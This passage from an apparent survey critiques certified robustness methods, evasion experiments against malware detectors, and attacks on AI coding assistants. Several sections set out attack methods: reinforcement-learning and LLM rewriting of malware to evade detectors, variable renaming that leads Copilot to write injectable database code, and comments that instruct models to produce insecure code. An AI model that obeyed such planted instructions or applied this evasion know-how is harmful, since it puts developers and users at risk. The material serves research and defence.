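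Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, this probability falls from 99% to 91% for a perturbation of length 0.5, to 63% for length 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, since for any longer perturbation there is some base classifier with the same p whose smoothed answer changes.

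A radius of 1.16 is too small for the standard CIFAR-10 test, which allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The certificate in the example covers L∞ changes only up to about 5/255. For a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, the base classifier would have to give the same answer on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies.

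Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides the object, so p falls. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to limit this fall. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images at an L2 distance of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using more noise for the larger distances. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. These were strong results for 2019, when no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

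Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying a photograph from 100 noisy copies, without certifying the result, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs. An attacker could make it abstain more often by adding a perturbation, within the certified radius, that brings the vote close to a tie.

### Bound propagation

Another way to certify an answer is to follow the whole set of permitted inputs through the network. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer with weights W and constants b. If the layer's inputs lie within r of their centres μ, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

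A made-up network takes one pixel, x = 0.5, as input and has two neurons that compute x and x − 0.1. Each neuron then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the network answers "A" if the score is above zero.

| Budget ε | First neuron | Second neuron | Calculated range of the score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
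| 0.04 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.1 |

At the smaller budget, the whole range is above zero, which proves that the answer stays "A". At the larger budget, the proof fails even though the true score is always 0.1, because the calculation combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second neuron's highest, and no single pixel value produces both.

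This kind of error compounds with depth. Suppose a layer takes two values, a and b, and computes (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, which rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but each layer multiplies the calculated range by √2, so the final range is 16 times too wide. ReLU adds another difficulty when a neuron's range includes zero, because the neuron may be on or off. A program can get tighter bounds by examining both cases separately, but 30 such neurons give about a billion combinations.

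Developers can make the proofs easier by training a network to have a low loss on the calculated bounds. Oddly, the loosest bounds work best. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, which makes training easier. The best recent methods combine these bounds with adversarial training.

A third approach limits how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance of 1 can never change a two-class score by more than K, then a score of 0.7 is safe within an L2 distance of 0.7/K. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a value for K, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024, which makes the safe distance too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from layers whose limit is exactly 1. It scales the design to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1 by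 up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type. Unlike smoothing, the method has no sampling error.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best L2 results for ImageNet have risen a good deal since 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracies of 74% at a distance of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. The method removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, and then classifies the result. But 1.5 is still a small distance for a photograph with 150,528 values. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, gives an L2 distance of 1.52.

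*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose how much noise to add to each image. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 45.27% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 17.84% at 1.25, and 8.83% at 1.75, which is just large enough to cover an L∞ budget of 8/255. A conventional smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 57.02% at 0.5 but none at 1.0.

Methods designed for L∞ do much better at that budget. The table gives the highest certified accuracies in two comparisons from 2026. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and the last row uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

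| Images and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 28.17% | 13.96% |

The 40.39% comes from SortNet, an older network that limits how fast its output can change. The TinyImageNet result is from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and the other two results are De Palma's. The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about 33 points above SortNet's certified record.

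The main reason for this gap is that a network simple enough to certify is a poor classifier, getting nearly half of the unaltered images wrong. Weak proofs are a smaller factor. De Palma's certifiable networks averaged 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 35.05% certified accuracy, a difference of only 1.35 percentage points.

Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. With careful tuning, plain interval bound propagation reached 35.35%, about the same as its more elaborate successors. They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by results on the test images, though both they and De Palma did this for their main results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results were almost always worse, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high.

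*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures for L1 distance on CIFAR-10, including 76.1% at a distance of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. But the calculation replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image. Unless it also bounds the error of that approximation, the result is an estimate, not a proof about the network.

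### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same under small perturbations of the input, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers know the right labels for their test images, so they can count only the certified answers that are correct. An operator does not know the right label, and an attacker who uses a large enough perturbation can move an image so far into the wrong class that the wrong answer is certified too.

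How distance is measured matters as much as the radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certification and security, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive perturbations. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change its pixel values by much more than any radius above, although a person would hardly notice.

With smoothing, each certificate also has a 0.1% chance of error, so up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images would be unsurprising. Methods without sampling still depend on correct software, and verification programs can have bugs. Talluri cites a test by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established programs.

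### Certificates for malware detectors

Gaussian noise suits pixels better than program bytes, because neighbouring byte values can stand for unrelated instructions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) points out that attackers also tend to insert bytes at particular places in a file instead of changing all of it slightly. The paper's detector therefore classifies one chunk of the file at a time, with the rest removed.

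A made-up example shows how chunks can give a certificate. A detector cuts a file into 100 chunks, classifies each separately and takes the majority answer. It classifies 80 chunks as malicious. An attacker who overwrites one continuous region 28 chunks long can change at most 29 chunks, so at least 51 votes for "malicious" remain. The proof needs no random sampling and holds whatever the attacker writes there. But if the attacker can append data, 61 new chunks that look harmless, with the other 20, would outvote the original 80.

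*RS-Del* (2023) certifies a detector against changes within a given edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Edit distance suits files better than a position-by-position comparison, because inserting one byte at the start shifts every later byte. The detector deletes bytes at random from many copies of the file, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a majority vote.

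However, the guarantee covers only small edits. If the detector deletes 99% of the bytes, a copy contains none of an attacker's r altered bytes with probability 0.99^r, which drops below one half at r = 69. Even a unanimous vote would therefore guarantee the answer for at most 68 altered bytes, in a detector that reads files of up to 2 megabytes. Malware authors can often add thousands of bytes. Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves the detector with less information to classify the file.

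Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, tried to certify a detector that uses 2,381 numerical features of a Windows program. The detector makes 50 copies of these features. In each copy, it sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. It then calculates the radius with the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p). In their example, 90 "malicious" votes out of 100 give p = 0.78 and R = 0.23.

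But the formula requires noise on every feature, and here about 72% of features reach the classifier unchanged in any one copy. Suppose the verdict depends on whether a single feature is above a threshold, and the file's value is just below it. About 96% of the copies would be judged malicious, which for σ = 0.3 implies a radius of about 0.5. Yet raising the feature slightly would flip most of the votes, so the radius is not a valid guarantee. Even a valid guarantee would apply to the features and not to the file, and a single edit to the file can change many features at once.

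The tests by Giri and colleagues also provide little evidence about evasion. The researchers used a program to change the malware's instructions without changing its behaviour, but even the unprotected detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed detector.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends certification to detectors of malicious network traffic. Between 91% and 100% of correctly classified samples were still classified correctly under attack, while certified accuracy was between 59% and 82%. The paper attributes the gap to cautious statistics based on only 200 noisy copies. Weak attacks could be another reason, since the attacker computed them on a different model and relied on them transferring to the detector.

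## Experiments on malware detectors

Certificates for malware detectors cover very few of the changes an attacker could make, so most of what is known about evading these detectors comes from experiments. Researchers alter malicious files and count how many a detector then misses. The share missed ranges from a few per cent to nearly all, depending on the detector and how well the attack suits it.

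### From a file to a list of numbers

A static detector examines a file without running it. It converts the file into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and a classifier turns these into a score. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes the features of EMBER, a standard research detector for Windows programs. These features include the file's size, the Windows functions it uses, the names and sizes of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and counts of text strings such as web addresses. Android detectors mostly use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages.

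An attacker with white-box access can perturb these numbers much as one perturbs pixels, but the resulting numbers may not correspond to any working program. Suppose an Android detector gives an app 2 points if it can send text messages and 1 point if it contacts an unknown network address, and flags any app with 2 points or more. A malicious app that signs its victims up to paid text services scores 3. The most effective change is to set the text-message feature to zero, but an app that can't send text messages can't carry out the fraud.

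Features can also depend on one another. Anything an attacker adds to a Windows program changes its size and usually its byte frequencies, so a perturbation that changes only one feature may describe a file that can't exist. Even if a matching file exists, the feature values don't show how to build it, because the detector discards most of the file when it computes them. In the terms used earlier for PDF files, an attack in feature space may have no counterpart in problem space.

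### Conditions for a valid attack

In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues set out what an attack on the file itself has to achieve. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, restate their four conditions:

1. The attacker makes only changes that are possible in a real file.
2. The altered program still does what the original did.
3. The program looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
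4. The changes survive any cleaning that the detector does before computing features.

These conditions replace the perturbation budget ε, and none of them limits the size of the change. One automatic method that Košťál and Jureček tested made the files in one collection more than eleven times as large on average.

The second condition causes the most trouble in practice. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that some parts of a file tolerate changes much better than others, depending on the format. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically. Some researchers therefore make only changes that should preserve the program's behavior by design, while others run the altered program and compare its actions with the original's. Others do neither, so a file that no longer runs can count as a successful evasion.

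### Attacks that see only the verdict

McFadden and colleagues studied how well an attacker could do with label-only access. Their attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program learns by attacking a substitute detector that the attacker has trained on different data. At each step it either makes another change to the malicious app or submits the app for a verdict. It receives a reward for getting past the detector and a small penalty for every change and every failed submission. All the changes come from a fixed list of additions that should leave the app's behaviour intact.

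REPLICANT was tested on seven Android detectors, each in three versions with 379, 10,000 or 11,912 features. The apps came from a collection of 224,965 published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malicious. An attack succeeded if the app got past the detector within twenty submissions. In the easiest setting, the substitute had the same design and features as the target. Across all 1,764 combinations, the substitute could differ from the target in design, features, training year or all three.

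| Attack | Success, same design and features | Success, all combinations | Average submissions, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Every attack used the same list of changes, so the differences in their success rates reflect strategy. A learned strategy succeeded about 19 percentage points more often than random choices. But random choices still succeeded more than half the time, so most of the danger comes from the list itself and from being allowed twenty attempts. A detector's operator could therefore get some protection by limiting repeated submissions.

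McFadden and colleagues also tried ordinary transfer from the substitute to the target, which worked for only 43.3% of apps. REPLICANT can keep altering an app after the target blocks it, whereas ordinary transfer makes no further changes to a finished adversarial example.

The 78.8% needs some qualification. The researchers worked out in advance how each change to an app would affect its features, and ran the attacks on the features. The result therefore depends on the argument that every combination of changes leaves a working app. They also tested only malware that every detector recognised before the attack, which excluded many samples. The misclassification rate for malware from 2022 was 63.8% even without an attack, so a lot of new malware would have evaded detection unchanged.

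Attacks on Windows detectors can be similarly effective when the attacker knows more. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows which features the detector uses and has similar training data, but can't see its internals. Their detector used 2,713 yes-or-no features and caught 87.5% of malware. Switching on 20 well-chosen features per file reduced this to 30%, and switching on 50 reduced it to 5%. The 30% result varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Switching on 20 random features had no effect. The attack was also designed to make each file look like a particular kind of harmless software, such as an office tool. This worked for 99% of the files that evaded detection with 20 added features.

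Random changes probably did so much better in the Android experiment because the attacker there could keep adding changes and resubmitting the app. Dautartas and colleagues gave the random attacker a single attempt with a fixed number of additions.

### Commercial antivirus products

Research detectors are easy to study but may be much weaker than the products people use. Košťál and Jureček compared both kinds of detector on two collections of Windows malware. They ran five programs that alter malware automatically, one of them in two configurations, and generally kept the version of each file that EMBER, a research detector, scored as least suspicious. Of the files EMBER had originally detected, 98.4% in one collection and 92.2% in the other evaded it after being altered.

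The EMBER model dates from 2018 and detected only 42.1% of the first collection before anyone altered the files. Its successor, EMBER2024, detected 97.6%, and the same kinds of attack seldom got past it. A high success rate against the older model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against current detectors.

The researchers also checked the altered files on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Most of the ten leading products resisted the attacks well, but some of the less prominent ones missed many of the altered files. Attacks designed against EMBER worked especially poorly against the leading products. In an earlier study that Košťál and Jureček describe, an attack that evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time evaded commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average.

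Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked, so the true evasion rates could be lower. The products on VirusTotal may also be weaker than the versions customers install, because they can run without extra checks such as watching the program's behaviour in the cloud.

VirusTotal results are also hard to interpret without a control. Some products recognise exact copies of known malware, so any change to a file may be enough to evade them. Košťál and Jureček mention a 2018 experiment in which a trained attack reduced the median number of products flagging a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, while random changes reduced it to 16. The training may therefore explain little of the attack's apparent success.

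Dautartas and colleagues submitted ten real malware files to VirusTotal before and after altering them. The average number of products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3 out of about 71, and the number fell for every file, by between 31% and 75%. They compared the altered files only with the originals, not with randomly altered copies, so the result shows that many products react to changes in a file but not how much the careful choice of changes contributed.

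The number of products that detect a file is an indirect measure of danger, since most people have only one product. If that number falls from 48 to 22, a user whose product is one of the 22 is as safe as before.

### Malware rewritten by language models

The attacks above make changes from a fixed set. A language model can instead rewrite the program's source code, which produces much more varied results but also more mistakes.

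*LLMalMorph* (2025) reports on 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs. An open model with 22 billion parameters rewrote the programs one function at a time, following six strategies, and a person repaired any code that did not compile. The repairs took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than their originals.

The size of the reduction varied greatly. The average share of products that flagged the smallest program, which had 230 lines, fell from 72.0% to 40.7%. The share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for four of the other programs, and by less than 2 points for at least three. Most variants of the larger programs would still have been flagged by more than half of the products.

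Many of the variants had probably stopped working properly. The researchers ran those with reduced detection rates and checked whether they made the same system calls as the original in nearly the same order. The share that did ranged from 20% to 86% across the ten programs, and was below half for five of them. The test is imperfect, because a variant could fail it yet do the same damage by other means, but the results suggest that counting every drop in detection as an evasion greatly overstates the attack's success.

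The abstract also gives an attack success rate of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector. This is the highest rate among 24 combinations of program and strategy, 15 of which had a rate of zero. The researchers had planned to test three such detectors on all ten programs, but two of the detectors recognised none of the originals and the third recognised only four.

The large number of variants is less informative than it looks because they come from only ten original programs. The team modified functions cumulatively, so one variant might contain a single rewritten function and the next might contain the same function plus another. Variants of the same program are therefore very similar, and testing more of them does little to show how well the method would work on a new program.

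Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and El-Khatib (2026), in *SecRL-Prune*, used even fewer samples. They tested whether a language model could still rewrite malware after they had shrunk the model, which would let attackers run it on cheap hardware. They removed 20% of the channels in certain layers of two 7-billion-parameter models, had each model rewrite one function in three malicious scripts, and checked that the rewritten scripts still worked. The table shows how many VirusTotal products flagged each version.

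| Script | Original | Rewritten by first model | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python script 1 | 28 of 63 | 12 | 9 |
| Python script 2 | 25 of 63 | 7 | 6 |
| JavaScript script | 9 of 62 | 1 | 1 |

Three samples are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to estimate how often. Even if the three scripts were a random sample and the method worked on all of them, a true success rate as low as 37% would be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. With ten successes out of ten, the lower limit would be 74%. The three scripts are also less varied than a random sample, because two belong to the same malware family. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues call the test an illustrative case study.

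They report no control either, such as how many products miss the same scripts after a person makes a trivial change. Without one, we can't tell how much the language model contributed. Fewer than half of the products recognised even the original scripts.

*LLMalMorph* compares its method with an existing attack that uses no language model, on four of the ten programs. The average VirusTotal detection rate of the language model's variants was up to 6 points lower for three programs and about 2 points higher for the fourth. Because the older attack produced only one variant per program, this is close to a tie. But both studies used small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 write far better code. They would presumably make fewer of the errors that slowed the experimenters and broke many variants.

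### Detectors that watch programs run

A dynamic detector runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. Evading such a detector should be harder, because added material that never runs does not appear in the record. An attacker has to change the program's behaviour, and some of that behaviour is essential to the attack. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt the victim's files.

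Dynamic detectors have weaknesses too. Malware can detect a sandbox and withhold its malicious behaviour, or wait until the sandbox's time limit has passed. Harmless programs can also look suspicious, as when a backup program encrypts thousands of files.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, tested a three-stage detector modelled on what antivirus companies disclose about their products. The first stage looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. The second is a static classifier that uses EMBER's features, and the third runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour. They altered 700 malware files under four assumptions: the attacker knew nothing about the detector's components, only the signatures, only the static classifier, or both. Attacks transferred to the full detector more often when the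 attacker knew more.

Signatures were surprisingly useful. In the most robust version of the detector, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. An operator therefore has good reason to keep them secret, but products often store them on the user's computer.

The behaviour stage was the weakest of the three, even though none of the attacks targeted it. It helped only when the researchers trained it on all 67,611 available behaviour records. When they used only the 3,373 records that were hard for the earlier stages to classify, it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Behaviour may be harder to disguise, but a dynamic detector won't necessarily catch more malware, because attackers may not need a disguise if the detector is poor at recognising malicious behaviour. Ponte and colleagues used an emulator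 that only imitates Windows, and they expect that a full virtual machine would give richer records but require more resources.

Processing time is also why companies don't run every file. Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second and computing the static features takes about a quarter of a second, while emulation takes about 8 seconds. The most robust version of the detector emulated every file that the first two stages had not already identified, and it needed at least 4 seconds per file on average. Faster versions let the static classifier approve files on its own when its confidence was high enough, so an attacker had to fool only that classifier.

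The version that was fastest to train caught about 96% of unaltered malware, with about 1% false alarms. It would have looked excellent in an ordinary test, but it was among the least robust to attack. It could be even weaker than the experiment shows, because the researchers designed their attacks against the detector's first stages and then transferred them to the full detector. An attacker who optimised against the full detector would do at least as well.

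### Hardening a detector and what it costs

Developers can also apply adversarial training to malware detectors. McFadden and colleagues did this in 15 rounds. In each round they trained a white-box version of REPLICANT against the detector, added the altered apps to the training data with the correct label, and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened other copies of the detector with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack. The table gives the average success rate of each white-box attack after this training.

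| Detectors hardened with | Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training with REPLICANT protected the detectors against both attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its examples. The older attack always picks the change that looks best at each step, so it keeps producing similar examples. REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it learns, and all the successful ones go into the training data.

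The protection depends on the defender knowing what changes the attacker can make. In another experiment, the team hardened the detector using only half of the list of changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full list succeeded 91.3% of the time.

Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary apps. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score was 80.4% for ordinary detectors and 74.8% for those hardened with REPLICANT. The loss was 1.5 points for one design and almost 18 for another.

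The F1 score doesn't show whether the loss came from false alarms or missed malware. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious, and catches 800 of the malicious ones with 190 false alarms. Its F1 score is about 80.4%. The score would fall to 74.8% if false alarms rose to about 340, or if false alarms stayed the same and the detector caught only about 710 malicious apps. An operator would need to know which had happened, because false alarms can block legitimate software on many computers at once. Ponte and colleagues considered false alarms so serious that they discarded every signature that flagged even one harmless file in their training data.

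Operators can move a detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms but more missed malware, or the reverse. According to figures that Košťál and Jureček cite, the original EMBER model caught more than 98.2% of malware at a false-alarm rate below 1%, and more than 92.99% at a rate below 0.1%. Operators could also move a hardened detector's threshold to keep the false-alarm rate it had before hardening, but it would then probably miss more malware.

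Detectors also need regular retraining because both malware and ordinary apps change. Over three years without updates, the ordinary detectors had an average F1 score of 26.7%. Monthly updates raised it to 49.8%, but REPLICANT's white-box version still succeeded 98.2% of the time. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors first and then updated them with ordinary new apps, the detectors lost some of their protection, and the attack succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding newly altered malware to each update reduced this to 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0%. However, the attacker kept the same strategy for all three years, and one who adapted to the updates would probably have done better.

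Retraining a detector on altered malware can make it miss more of that malware if the labels are wrong. Košťál and Jureček trained a detector that missed 26.1% of the altered files in one of their collections. When they added altered malware labeled "harmless", making up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files hardly changed. This is poisoning rather than evasion, but an evasion attack could cause it by accident if a company labels its new training data with a detector that the attack has already fooled.

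## Experiments on AI coding assistants

AI coding assistants can write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, even without an attack. To show that a perturbation causes a flaw, researchers therefore need to know how often the assistant writes flawed code when the input is unperturbed. They also need to check that the code works, because code can be hard to exploit simply because it does nothing.

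### Typing errors in the prompt

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested whether tiny changes to a request can make the resulting code insecure. It used CWEval, a set of programming tasks in five languages. Each task has one test for whether the code works and another for a particular kind of security flaw.

The researchers altered the task descriptions in three ways: replacing one character with a random letter, replacing three characters within one token (a word or piece of a word), or swapping a whole token for a similar one. They tried six changes of each kind for each token, or 18 per token. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions.

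The table shows how the three main models did before any changes. In each cell, the first figure is the share of programs that worked, and the second is the share that both worked and were secure.

| Language | CodeLlama (70B) | DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0% / 10.0% | 50.0% / 21.7% | 61.7% / 33.3% |
| C++ | 41.3% / 19.0% | 54.0% / 22.2% | 71.4% / 52.4% |
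| Go | 40.4% / 14.0% | 36.8% / 15.8% | 63.2% / 38.6% |
| JavaScript | 49.3% / 26.1% | 65.2% / 39.1% | 60.9% / 43.5% |
| Python | 76.0% / 40.0% | 82.7% / 38.7% | 88.0% / 56.0% |

More than half of DeepSeek-Coder's working Python programs were insecure even though the prompts contained no errors.

One of the Python tasks is to write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. An archive stores a path for each file, and the path can include "..", which means "go up one folder". A malicious archive can therefore write a file outside the chosen folder, perhaps over a system file. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that refused to unpack the archive if any file would end up outside the folder. The researchers then changed "otherwise," in the prompt to "otherwiseV". The new code checked that the archive and the folder existed, then unpacked everything without checking the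 paths. It would still work on any normal archive, and a hurried reviewer might be reassured by its checks.

At most of the positions where a change could affect the outcome, only a few of the 18 changes did, so the exact letters mattered more than the misspelling itself. At a few positions, often in the task description's worked examples, almost any change made a difference. Some changes helped, and in one task, altering "user ID" led Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had previously left out. But on average the changes did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

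Sternfeld and colleagues report that many types of flaw are sensitive to changes in the prompt, but their main measure counts a type as affected if at least 10 of about 2,000 altered prompts (0.5%) change the result. A type can therefore count as affected even if a developer's typing error would almost never matter.

The experiment shows that these models are fragile, but not that an attacker can control them, because the changes were random and an attacker can't normally misspell somebody else's request. It leaves out the leading commercial models because testing thousands of prompts per task on them would have cost too much and outsiders can't access their internal states.

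### Predicting flaws in advance

Sternfeld and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states can be used to predict insecure code before the model writes any. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt and predict whether the code will be both working and secure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case of working, secure code above a randomly chosen case that isn't both. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

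The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling untrusted input, such as the missing path check, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one setting, such as a weak encryption method. This may be because a path check changes the structure of the whole function, so the model has to plan for it early, whereas it can choose an encryption method when it reaches the relevant word. The researchers grouped the flaws by hand and acknowledge that others need to confirm the grouping. At an AUC of 0.753, a probe would misrank about a quarter of pairs of flawed and secure code samples, so it might help decide which code to review first but couldn't replace the review.

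### Attacks through a project's own code

An attacker who can't edit the developer's request may still be able to edit something else the assistant reads. Assistants automatically collect code from elsewhere in a project and add it to the prompt, usually without telling the model who wrote it. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who is allowed to contribute to the project. The attacker renames variables, which doesn't change the program's behaviour, so a reviewer has no reason to object. When a colleague later asks the assistant for a new feature, the assistant reads the renamed variables and writes insecure code.

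The team demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, by removing one word from a variable's name in a web application. Copilot had previously written a safe database search. After the change, it repeatedly wrote one that let users insert their own database commands. GitHub appears to have fixed this case after the team reported it.

They also tested eight models on the Python part of CWEval. An attack counted as successful only if the code still worked but failed a security test that it had passed before. The success rate averaged 52.26%. It was 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, 50% against GPT-4.1 and up to 66.67% against a small open model. The flaws are hard to spot in review because the insecure programs typically lacked a check and contained nothing obviously wrong.

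These percentages come from very few programs. The Python part has about 25 tasks, and the models solved only 36% to 52% of them securely before the attack, which left roughly 9 to 13 programs to attack per model. Each attack took an average of 4,144 attempts for GPT-4.1 and 4,690 for Claude. The attacker would have to make these attempts on a private copy of the victim's setup, and an attack that worked there might fail if the victim's assistant collected different code. The prompts also included an instruction to follow the naming conventions of the surrounding code, which probably made the names more influential.

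However, trying renamings without guidance worked nearly as well as the guided search on most of the open models, and slightly better on one. This fits the results of Sternfeld and colleagues. If random changes occasionally remove a security check, an attacker who can try thousands of them in private will often find one that does.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) describes an earlier attack that needs more access. The attacker controls what the editor sends to the assistant, for instance through a malicious extension, and adds the same short comment to every query. An attacker with that much control over a developer's editor may have easier ways to do damage.

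### Instructions in comments

Comments are notes in a program that the computer ignores but a language model reads. An attacker can use them to tell the model directly to write insecure code. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, compared such instructions with less direct methods in 2,800 trials. Averaged over four models, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4% under attack. The table gives the share for each method.

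| | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama (7B) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit insecure instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Insecure code as an example | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |
| Subtle hint | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |

Nearly all of the effect on GPT-4 came from explicit instructions. The model followed the instructions in the comments, which is closer to obedience than to misperception. The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. The trials were split equally among the methods, so GPT-4's average under attack should be about 33%, but the paper gives 40%. All four models were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026.

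*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) found an even larger effect in ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the programs were vulnerable when a comment contained an insecure instruction, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks were different, so the comment may not explain the whole gap. Extra training to follow instructions made little difference, with averages of 86.5% for models without it and 84.5% for those with it.

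Both teams also tried to detect the attacks. The best single screening tool that Munir and colleagues tested missed about a third of the vulnerable programs. Del Orbe and colleagues report that their system detected 89.1% of attacks with 0.3% false alarms. But part of the system looks for phrases such as "required" and "backward compatibility", which were common in the attacks they had written. An attacker who knew this could use other words, and the team did not test the system against such an attacker.

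### Frontier assistants in 2026

Most current assistants are agents that open files, edit them and run programs on their own. No study has yet repeated the XOXO experiment on the strongest agents, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness in November 2026. Agents were given the same task in two versions of a project. Code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

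In the first experiment, agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 were given 96 tasks in which they had to write a web application alongside unrelated ones. Having insecure applications alongside reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having none. The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to fill in missing code where a mistake could corrupt the computer's memory, and the project contained similar code they could copy. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure.

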